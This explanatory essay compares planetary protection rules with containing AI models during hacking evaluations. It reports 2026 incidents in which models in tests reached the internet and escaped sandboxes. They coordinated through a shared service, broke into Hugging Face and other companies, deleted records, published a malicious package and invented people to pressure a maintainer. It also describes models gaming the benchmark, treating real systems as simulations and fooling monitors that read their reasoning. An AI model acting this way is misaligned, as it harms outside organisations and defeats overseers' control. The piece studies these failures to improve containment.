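# Planetary protection rules as a model for containing untested AI systems

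## What planetary protection is, and how it compares with testing an AI system

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from carrying Earth life to other worlds, and of keeping the samples they bring back from harming Earth. Its rules come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958. According to *Planetary protection* (Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues, 2023), the Ranger probes to the Moon were the first to follow such a code, in 1961, and every planetary mission since has taken some precautions. These have ranged from preparing a few documents to sterilizing the whole spacecraft.

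A company that has just trained an AI model is in a comparable position, because it has to run tests to find out what the model can do. During those tests, the model might act on computers outside the test, and the testers might spoil their own measurements. Although no one has yet found life beyond Earth, planetary scientists have spent more than sixty years on procedures for a similar pair of hazards.

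### Contamination in two directions

Forward contamination happens when organisms or organic material from Earth reach another world and spoil the study of it. Suppose a Mars lander carries a few bacterial spores (dormant, very hardy cells) in its drill. The drill pushes them into the soil, an instrument detects biological molecules, and the scientists cannot tell whether they have found Martian life or contamination from Earth. In its current policy, COSPAR (2026) calls this a "false positive" and warns that one could keep a sample in containment and subject every later mission to stricter rules than it needs. Dead material can also mislead scientists, so COSPAR asks many missions for a list of the organic substances aboard, which later scientists can check their findings against.

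Backward contamination happens when possibly harmful material from another world reaches Earth. For example, a capsule of Martian rock might split on landing, and dust would blow across the desert before any laboratory had checked it for living things. So far this hazard has been mostly theoretical. Spacecraft have brought material back from places such as the Moon, asteroids and a comet, which have little if any likelihood of supporting life, according to Physics Today's *Protecting planets beyond Earth*. Rock from Mars would be a greater concern because life is more plausible there.

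A sample-return mission has to deal with both hazards, and they interact. An Earth microbe that travelled to Mars and back in a sample tube could be mistaken for a Martian one in the laboratory. COSPAR therefore expects the spacecraft to be clean when it leaves Earth, even though the greater worry is what it brings back.

The policy has two objectives. Missions must not compromise the scientific study of chemical evolution and of the origin and evolution of life, and they must not expose Earth to hazards in the material they bring back. For Mars, COSPAR ranks the safety of Earth highest. The policy protects Mars as scientific evidence, and COSPAR points out on its panel's page that it does not protect the Moon or the planets for their own sake. A lander covered in spores would therefore breach the rules even if the spores harmed nothing on Mars, because they could ruin the next search for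 life there. The policy puts no constraints on missions in Earth orbit.

### From the treaty to the spacecraft

Scientists worried about contamination before the law addressed it. In 1958 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and D. B. Cowie wrote that scientists were "able to spoil certain possibilities for scientific investigations for a considerable interval" before they could use them. That year the International Council of Scientific Unions adopted a code of conduct on contamination and set up COSPAR. NASA opened a Planetary Quarantine Office in 1963, according to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), and COSPAR set numerical limits for Mars a year later.

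The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gave planetary protection a legal basis. Under Article IX, states must explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", and avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including private ones, so a government must authorize and continually supervise what its companies do there. The treaty does not define "harmful contamination", as Coustenis and colleagues note, and the question is still open. At COSPAR's assembly in Florence in August 2026, scientists began to discuss what the phrase should mean for Mars, according to *What We Could Lose by Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (2026).

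In practice, COSPAR's policy supplies the missing detail. *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* (Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as globally supported but not legally binding. A panel of space agency representatives and independent scientists, in roughly equal numbers, reviews new peer-reviewed research and recommends changes, which COSPAR's governing bureau must validate. Neither the chair nor the vice-chairs may represent an agency. The bureau approved the current version in November 2025, and COSPAR published it in January 2026. The policy sorts missions into five categories by destination and planned activity.

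National agencies turn this into instructions. NASA's directive covers contamination in both directions, as the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) sets out. Its Planetary Protection Officer writes detailed requirements for each type of mission, according to *The Astrobiology Primer* (2006). COSPAR lets the people who build the spacecraft choose how to meet the requirements, and the national authority certifies that they have done so.

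### Testing a model of unknown ability

In AI development, the closest equivalent to a mission is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, which developers often run before release. For example, a company might want to know how well an unreleased model can hack. The testers assemble several hundred pieces of software with security flaws and hide a short string of text, the "flag", in each one. The model is supposed to reach the flag only by exploiting a flaw. Each attempt at a task is called a run, and a full evaluation may take thousands of runs. The model's score is the share of flags it captures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation of this kind and gives two reasons for running it: to learn what the company's models can do, and to decide which safeguards they need on release.

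Safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a developer adds to a released model, such as a program that recognizes a request for help with a cyberattack and blocks it. Testers often switch them off, because a low score with a filter running could mean either a weak model or a good filter. A user may also find a way around the filter later, and anyone who steals the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, can run the model without it. A company that wants to know the worst case therefore has to test the model without safeguards. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason in July for leaving out the filters it uses in its products when it estimates "maximal cyber capabilities". Anthropic, another leading developer, calls the practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

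The drawback is that a model is least restrained when its makers know least about it. Containment then depends heavily on the sandbox, a computing environment that testers build to keep the model from reaching anything outside. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. When the model sends an instruction to run a program or edit a file, the sandbox carries it out, within limits on what code can run and whether the effects can reach the outside world. The sandbox contains a model during a hacking test in roughly the way a sealed vessel contains Martian rock.

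### Matching the two

Few published works compare planetary protection with AI testing. COSPAR's policy does not mention AI, and the early papers on containing AI systems took their comparisons from computer security. The parallels below are inferred from similarities in how the two problems are structured, and some hold better than others.

In this comparison, the model corresponds to Mars, the unexplored thing that people want to learn about. The tasks, tools and instructions that the testers bring correspond to the spacecraft, and everyone and everything outside the sandbox corresponds to Earth.

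In AI testing, backward contamination occurs when a model under test acts on systems outside the test. In the hacking evaluation, the model might break into a stranger's server or copy its weights to a machine the company does not control. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, each reported a case of backward contamination in the summer of 2026.

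Forward contamination is anything the testers introduce that spoils the result. Leaked answers are the clearest example. If somebody posts the solutions to the hacking tasks online and the company later trains a model on that page, a high score may reflect memory rather than skill. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. OpenAI lists using answers found on public websites among the common shortcuts models take to earn a reward without doing the task as intended.

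Cues that reveal the test distort its results in a less obvious way. An improbable company name in the task files, or a network with no other users, may be enough to show the model that its surroundings are fake. Some models can tell tests from ordinary use and behave differently in each, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The testers then learn how the model behaves when it recognizes a test, not how it will behave with customers. The model may hold back more than it would in ordinary use, or it may attack a system more freely because it takes the system to be fake.

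The analogy is imperfect because a model, unlike a spore, can look for a gap in its containment and fetch material that spoils the experiment. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models left their sandbox, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the solutions to the test they had been given. This single act was backward contamination, because it reached an outsider's computers, and it also ruined the measurement. Space missions mostly face these two hazards on different legs of the journey and handle them with different precautions, but AI testers cannot count on that separation.

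### Where AI containment came from

Researchers were studying how to contain AI systems during tests well before any system needed it. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) asked how anyone could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks, without knowing its abilities or motives. They wanted containment to prevent the system from tampering with its surroundings without authorization and to keep the testers' observations of it reliable. These two aims correspond closely to the two directions of contamination in planetary protection.

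The paper's main example is a system that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A capable enough system might use such a bug to write the largest number the score field can hold, then look for flaws in the computer hosting the game to get a higher one. That could put it on an ordinary server with internet access. The system would need neither malice nor a wish to survive to do this, although the paper lists self-preservation among the goals that a system under test might develop. The example is still relevant, since OpenAI described the models in its July 2026 incident as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

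Testing is the main way to learn how capable an AI system is and what it is inclined to do, but Babcock and colleagues point out that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." Before testing begins, a container therefore has to be strong enough for a system much more intelligent than its builders expect.

They went on to list what a container must do. Some requirements are meant to hold the system in. The container should block every unintended channel, including radio interference and the internet, and let testers restore the hardware to a pristine state after each test. The other requirements protect the measurement. The system must have no control over the log files, testers must be able to repeat a run and get the same result, and experiments that share hardware must not pass information to one another. Disconnecting the computer from every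 network, the precaution most people think of first, helps to hold the system in but does not protect the integrity of the data.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) agreed with sceptics that containment was no long-term solution. They presented it as a tool for testing and developing systems that would eventually be safe without it. Every major sandboxing product they looked at had been found to have critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They also worried that researchers might grow impatient with a container that got in the way of their work, and disable something important to get around it. They argued for starting work on containment early because many of the scenarios they considered allowed no second chance after an escape.

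In 2016 the three thought that nothing beyond cheap, light measures was necessary for research at the time, or likely to be adopted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now gives the subject its own heading, "Secure evaluation infrastructure", among its priorities.

### Biosafety levels and what they leave out

When AI developers borrow from biology, they usually adapt biosafety levels, the graded standards that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined "AI Safety Levels" modelled loosely on them. Version 1.0 set a series of capability thresholds, with stricter requirements at each one. This scheme is sensible for a developer that has some idea of what its model can do.

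But a laboratory can usually name the organism it is working with and look up how it spreads and whom it harms. Planners of planetary protection lack that knowledge. COSPAR notes in its policy that a universal test for biological hazards, or a supposedly proven method of sterilization, might not be credible until scientists have examined the samples for signs of life, and that realistic protocols can follow only after they have studied an actual life form. Babcock and colleagues described much the same circular problem for AI, and assigning a safety level in advance does not solve it.

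Planetary protection also deals with a place that people may be able to spoil only once. A microbiologist who contaminates a culture can grow another, but if Earth organisms begin to multiply on Mars, later missions may be unable to study the planet in its original state. An AI test is only partly similar. The company can start each run from a fresh copy of the weights, so a botched run does not have to damage the model for the next one. It is much harder to remove test answers that have spread across the internet, or a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine.

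The rules also differ in timing. Scientists adopted the 1958 code before any spacecraft had reached even the Moon, so they had no accident to learn from, whereas AI developers have had real escapes to study since the summer of 2026. This early adoption is the most attractive feature of the rules for anyone who wants AI developers to prepare for failures they have not yet had. The rules have a drawback as a precedent, however. The return procedures have never had to contain an extraterrestrial organism, so their clean record may mean only that the Moon and the asteroids had no life.

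## How AI models reached real systems during tests in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had acted on outsiders' computers during tests of hacking ability. All of these were cases of backward contamination, but they came about in three ways. OpenAI's models broke out of sandboxes that the company had tried to seal. Anthropic, Meta and Google had models in sandboxes that were open to the internet by mistake. AISI had given its models internet access on purpose.

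The law firm Lowenstein compared the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases for company lawyers, and warned that anyone who treats them as the same problem will fix the wrong thing. A stronger sandbox would not have helped Anthropic, for example, because its models never had to break out of one.

### A seal that the models broke

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with its usual filters off. A research prototype that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, played a smaller part. Both worked as agents, meaning they used software tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

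The company believed it had cut these agents off from the internet. Its sandboxes had one deliberate opening, an internal service that could download software packages from the internet and supply them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, on 8 July agents began using a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet.

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. Over the next few days, they ran commands on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for its internal systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents also used accounts on four other services, and by 19 July some agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

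The barriers between runs also failed. OpenAI had meant agents with different tasks to work alone, but they left messages for one another in the package service. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to study what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated through these messages over several days. About 1,200 agents took part, each in a separate sandbox, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Once one agent had found a way out, others could use it too, so the sandboxes gave much less protection than they would have without a shared service.

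Hard tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the benchmark, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Most of them already had the correct flag, but they had read a public description of ExploitGym and were trying to satisfy an extra check that OpenAI's scoring program did not perform. The attack on Hugging Face therefore did not improve their scores.

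The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it said it had paused a different pre-release model that left its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### A seal that was never there

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organizations.

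All six were capture-the-flag exercises hosted by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for developers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were actually online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The models then got into real systems through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords.

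The most serious harm occurred because Irregular had given its fictional target a name that happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and attacked it. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted records, according to Anthropic's longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September.

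In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

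Anthropic's first search had missed some records. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from training and many kinds of tests and found no other case as severe.

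Three other developers had incidents in tests that Irregular ran. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected their statements in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*. OpenAI said that a mistake in Irregular's testing environment had connected its models to the internet, and that one of them attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta confirmed that a Muse Spark model had hacked another company, and it also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Reuters, in *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, relays a report in The Information that the model changed that company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective.

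Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May and said the models ended each intrusion once they identified the company as real. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the models retrieved no information.

These statements show that a developer who hires an evaluator is also exposed to the evaluator's errors. Several competitors can be exposed to the same weakness without any of them knowing. The statements do not establish that a single mistake caused all the incidents at Irregular, which told Axios in July that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

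### Access granted on purpose

AISI ran seven models on two practice networks, for a total of 122 runs, to compare the networks. Its testers had switched off the developers' filters and deliberately given the models internet access, partly so the models could download tools and partly for realism. A sandbox still separated the models from AISI's other systems, and according to AISI's *Incident Report*, no model tried to break out of it.

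The testers did not expect the models to target people outside the tests. Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it concluded that several cases had come close and that preventing harm had depended on human vigilance.

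The set-up was partly to blame. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, but in others the model had the instructions it needed and still broke the rules. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Models can misuse internet access even when their task has nothing to do with hacking. Willison describes OpenAI agents that were given supposedly controlled web access for a research benchmark and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and also found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents.

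In cases like these, a containment failure is hard to separate from permitted access. OpenAI had connected its package service to the internet for one purpose, and its agents used that connection for general internet access.

### Who noticed, and when

Most of the testers learned late what their models had done. The dates below come from the organizations' own accounts and, for Google, from the press report that Willison quotes.

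| Incident | Activity outside the test | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Hugging Face, which announced an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April onwards | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July, in a search of past runs |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August |
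| Gemini models at three companies | May | Google knew by July and confirmed it on 18 September |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July |

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. Agents in training had reached the internet through the package service by 26 May, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down the package service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not yet grasped that agents were passing messages to one another, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

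Organizations do not reliably notice when a model has entered their systems. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but Anthropic got in touch with two of the three organizations in its July account, and neither had noticed anything. Google decided that its incidents did not warrant disclosure because the models had done no harm, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. The number of known incidents therefore depends on who has searched and who has chosen to publish. By the end of August, METR (2026) had done an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

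AISI responded fastest, containing the activity within about an hour of the alert. But the alert came from its general security monitoring, three days after the activity began. AISI had no live monitoring of the runs. Anthropic says live monitoring would have exposed its own problem sooner, and both organizations have since introduced it.

### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). It had told the models they had no internet access, so they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise, which the company thought was arguably reasonable. The company was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped after identifying a target as real.

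By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models may have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September the company called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs.

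New experiments led to the change. In July, Anthropic had relied mostly on reading the models' written reasoning, in which Claude regularly called the internet a simulation. Its researchers then tested whether that stated belief explained the behaviour. They restarted Mythos 5 at various points in its run and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without what had led up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. If the model had simply been mistaken, correcting the mistake should have changed its behaviour more than it did.

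The research model may have stopped only by luck, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often, so clearer instructions might have prevented the most damaging of the first three incidents.

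Anthropic also tested new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. It found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended. Under the revised explanation, that isolation matters more, because testers cannot count on a model to stop on its own when it reaches real systems.

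Newer models may be somewhat safer. In a simulated version of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the difference. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model it tested, but that the two organizations disagree about why newer models did better. The rival explanation is that the newer models detect that they are being tested. That would be forward contamination, because the test itself would have produced the reassuring result. Anthropic is also cautious, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly in this experiment, that their surroundings were simulated.

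METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, covers the company's general risk report from August and draws only on that document. For now, the revised explanation rests mainly on Anthropic's own experiments, although the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check its analysis.

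### A hypothetical test

These incidents add realistic details to the hacking evaluation described earlier. Suppose the unreleased model is more capable than any the company has released. The company hires an outside evaluator to build the tasks and host them in the evaluator's own sandboxes. It then switches off the model's safeguards and orders 10,000 runs. The company keeps the model weights on its own machines, and each sandbox is supposed to have only one outside connection, to the model.

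The number of runs is plausible, since Anthropic says evaluators run such tests many thousands of times. At that scale, a failure that happens once in several thousand runs will probably happen at least once. If one run in ten lasted ten hours, about the length of the shortest run in Anthropic's incidents, those runs alone would produce 10,000 hours of activity, too much for people to watch in full. The evaluator has told the company that the sandboxes have no internet access, but nobody has checked this yet.

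## Judging whether the harm could be undone

The unchecked sandboxes in the hypothetical test matter more if the company couldn't undo the resulting harm. The rules for Mars depend on a similar judgement about what people could undo.

### Why contamination counts as permanent

A bacterial spore can survive spaceflight and stay dormant for millennia, according to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* If it reaches somewhere warm and wet enough, it can start to divide, and the amount of contamination then no longer depends on how much the spacecraft carried. Scientists would have no way to find all its descendants, or to kill them without also killing any native life. *The Astrobiology Primer* therefore lists avoiding "irreversible changes" to other worlds among the aims of planetary protection.

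The scientific loss could be permanent even if the organisms died out. If microbes from a lander spread through a patch of damp soil and consumed its organic molecules before freezing, a later mission could not reconstruct the original chemistry. Ice is also easy to lose. The ice that NASA's Phoenix lander exposed in 2008 turned to vapour within days (Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues, 2026, *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable*). Layered ice at the Martian poles records up to 30 million years of climate history, and no mission has yet taken a core from it.

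COSPAR considers it extremely unlikely that Earth microbes would multiply on another world, because most of the surfaces look hostile to all known life. Spores in dry, irradiated dust may do no more than cause false readings in a nearby instrument. But scientists do not know where any habitable spots are, and they might discover one only by contaminating it.

### A precaution with an end date

COSPAR limits this precaution to a period of biological exploration, when a leading concern is keeping a world in its native state so that scientists can make a first search for life. COSPAR sets this period at 50 years from a spacecraft's launch for Mars, and at 1,000 years from the start of this century for icy worlds, which are round bodies with an outer layer mostly of water ice, such as Jupiter's moon Europa.

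The period sets how far ahead engineers must look. A team planning a Mars orbiter has to keep the chance of a crash within set limits for 50 years, but doesn't have to count a crash in the sixtieth year. *Testing the hypothesis* (Sinibaldi, 2026) reports that the European Space Agency (ESA) had to run collision simulations covering the 1,000 years for JUICE, a spacecraft now on its way to Jupiter's moons. These figures are assumptions about how long a first search will take, not measurements of how long contamination lasts, and a dormant spore could easily outlive the 50 years.

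The end of the period for protecting Mars keeps moving because the search for life there has taken longer than anyone planned. In 1964 COSPAR asked for Mars to stay clean until scientists had satisfactorily carried out the search, but set no date. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* describes attempts to quantify the period. In 1965 Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman measured it by the work to be done, which they put at 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments. In 1969 COSPAR adopted a 20-year period, from 1968 to 1988. By 1988, only NASA's two Viking landers, launched in 1975, had tested Martian soil for life.

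By 2006 the agencies were using rolling limits that restart with every launch. The period for a spacecraft launched in 2030 runs to 2080, and the period for one launched in 2040 runs to 2090. Protection therefore continues as long as anyone keeps sending spacecraft, whereas the period for icy worlds ends around the year 3000. Rolling limits have a practical advantage, because missions launched just before a fixed deadline would have to look only a few years ahead. But they also mean that the agencies never reach a date when they must ask whether they have done the search.

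NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has raised that question in a directive, which Cowing (2026) republished as *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. Isaacman writes that planners once expected astronauts to follow the first robots quickly, and that the "original 50-year" period is now closing. That period is hard to reconcile with the National Academies' dates of 1968 to 1988, although 50 years from the Viking launches did end in 2025. He wants NASA to rely less on detailed cleaning rules and more on calculated risk, and has asked for recommendations by December 2026. Cowing (2026) reports in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* that the panel has endorsed a proposal that would also let Mars missions rely on calculated risk, but would keep the 50-year period. At the end of September, COSPAR's bureau still had to approve the proposal.

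### What waiting is worth

Two papers from 1974 explain why a permanent loss deserves extra caution. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody is sure what it is worth. If the planners expect to learn more later, developing now means giving up the chance to act on what they learn, a loss they could easily overlook. Economists call the value of that chance "option value," or "quasi-option value" for Arrow and Fisher's version. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* reached a similar result, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often. Both results hold even if the planners are indifferent to risk.

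Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can release a model now or test it first. Releasing it now gains the company 10 if the model is safe and loses it 150 if the model is harmful, and the chance of harm is 5 per cent. Testing takes time, which cuts the gain from a safe model to 8.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, harm is permanent | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 | 2.0 |
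| Wait for a perfect test | 0.95 × 8 | 7.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 150 | 0.1 |
| Release now, harm can be stopped at a cost of 20 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 | 8.5 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so a company that compared it only with never releasing would go ahead. Waiting for a perfect test has a much higher expected value, because the company then releases the model only if it is safe. The gain comes entirely from learning whether the model is safe. Waiting without learning anything has an expected value of 0.1, so the delay lowers the expected value by 1.9 and the test adds 7.5.

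The test does not have to be very good to justify waiting. If it catches a share *c* of harmful models and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 0.1 + 7.5*c*. That is more than 2.0 once *c* passes 0.253, so the test only needs to catch more than about a quarter of harmful models.

If the company can stop the harm after a total loss of 20, however, releasing now is worth 8.5 and is better than waiting even for a perfect test. With these figures, the two choices are equal when the loss is 38. Releasing now would also be better, even with a permanent loss of 150, if the chance of harm were below about 1.3 per cent. Besides irreversibility, the case for waiting therefore requires a real chance of serious harm and a test that somebody will actually run.

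### Whether Mars is overprotected

Critics of the Mars rules dispute both of these conditions. Fairén and Schulze-Makuch argued in *The overprotection of Mars* (2013) that the cost of sterilizing spacecraft holds back a more ambitious search for life. In *The overprotection of Mars?* (2013), a news article about the dispute, Alberto Fairén argued that one more unsterilized lander would change little. If Earth life cannot thrive on Mars, spacecraft need no special cleaning. If it can, it is most likely there already, because meteorites have had four billion years to carry it there and space agencies have not always sterilized their spacecraft.

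The argument from meteorites is weaker than it looks. Microbes that crossed billions of years ago would have evolved separately ever since. Finding their descendants would be a major discovery, and microbes recently carried from Earth could obscure it. Earth life may also have reached one site without reaching every habitable pocket. Scientific American's *Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?* reports that Fairén also thinks native organisms would easily fight off poorly adapted microbes from Earth. That might protect the native organisms, but it would not help scientists tell the two apart.

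Fairén accepts that a mission looking for life may need some sterilization, so that it does not detect microbes it brought from Earth. The disagreement is therefore mostly about other missions, which could contaminate a site that a later search will need.

Catharine Conley, then NASA's Planetary Protection Officer, and John Rummel, then chair of COSPAR's panel, wrote in a published rebuttal that scientists already review the rules continuously, and that expense is an objection only if the goal is not worth the money. Rummel added, in *The overprotection of Mars?*, that the critics' proposed changes were almost the same as the existing rules. He complained that the critics had not explained what astrobiology would gain from introducing Earth organisms into the places where they can grow. In his view, Viking had shown that engineers could solve the problem, and agencies should invest in making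 the solutions cheaper.

The critics' better argument is that people may reach Mars before anyone has properly searched it for life. In *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*, Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2017) pointed out that no mission had set out to explore Special Regions, the places where Martian life might survive or Earth microbes might multiply. They blamed planetary protection for much of this. Agencies and companies were planning to send astronauts in the 2030s, and astronauts carry microbes that cleaning can't eliminate. If they land before the search takes place, they will bring those microbes to Mars before anyone has examined the evidence that decades of spacecraft cleaning were meant to protect.

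Rummel and Conley replied that there was still time to explore Mars properly. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* answers that this was the critics' original point, and that without a change of policy no true life-seeking mission will reach Mars before astronauts do. The theory of option value supports the critics, since waiting is worth very little if nobody learns anything in the meantime. But it favours sending clean spacecraft to the Special Regions soon, not dirty ones, and Rummel's appeal to Viking suggests that this is possible.

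The two sides also disagree about cost. Fairén said that Viking spent over 10 per cent of its one-billion-dollar budget on planetary protection, and told Scientific American that the cost of a life-seeking mission "could easily double". ESA's figures are much lower. Blizovsky (2026) reported for the Israeli science site Hayadan that in April 2026 ESA put the measures at up to about 5 per cent of the mission's cost for Rosalind Franklin, its planned Mars rover, and under 1 per cent for the Trace Gas Orbiter, which is already orbiting Mars.

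Silvio Sinibaldi of ESA's safety office presented the agency's cost study to COSPAR's panel in January. The study covered staff, facilities, consumables and changes to design and operations. For Mars landers, Sinibaldi put the cost specific to planetary protection at up to or around 5 per cent, more than half of it for facilities and new methods. The facility for Beagle 2, a lander launched in 2003, may have accounted for 10 to 15 per cent because it was Europe's first of its kind. It was then too small for work on the later rover. For JUICE, the figure was well below 1 per cent, partly because the spacecraft needed most of the same measures to survive Jupiter's radiation.

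These numbers make a doubling hard to believe, since Rosalind Franklin is itself a mission to search for life. But ESA's contracts prevented it from publishing the absolute sums, so outsiders cannot check the percentages. The study also covers only missions that ESA chose to build, so it leaves out any mission to a Special Region that nobody proposed because the rules looked too demanding. Fairén cares most about the loss of those missions.

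### Worlds to preserve and worlds to use

Both sides in that dispute want to protect or speed up science. Others disagree about what Mars is for. Wiener and Hamilton, in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, describe competing visions of space. One is to extract resources for people on Earth. Another is to settle other planets, partly as insurance against catastrophe. A third is to preserve those planets for science, future generations and any native life.

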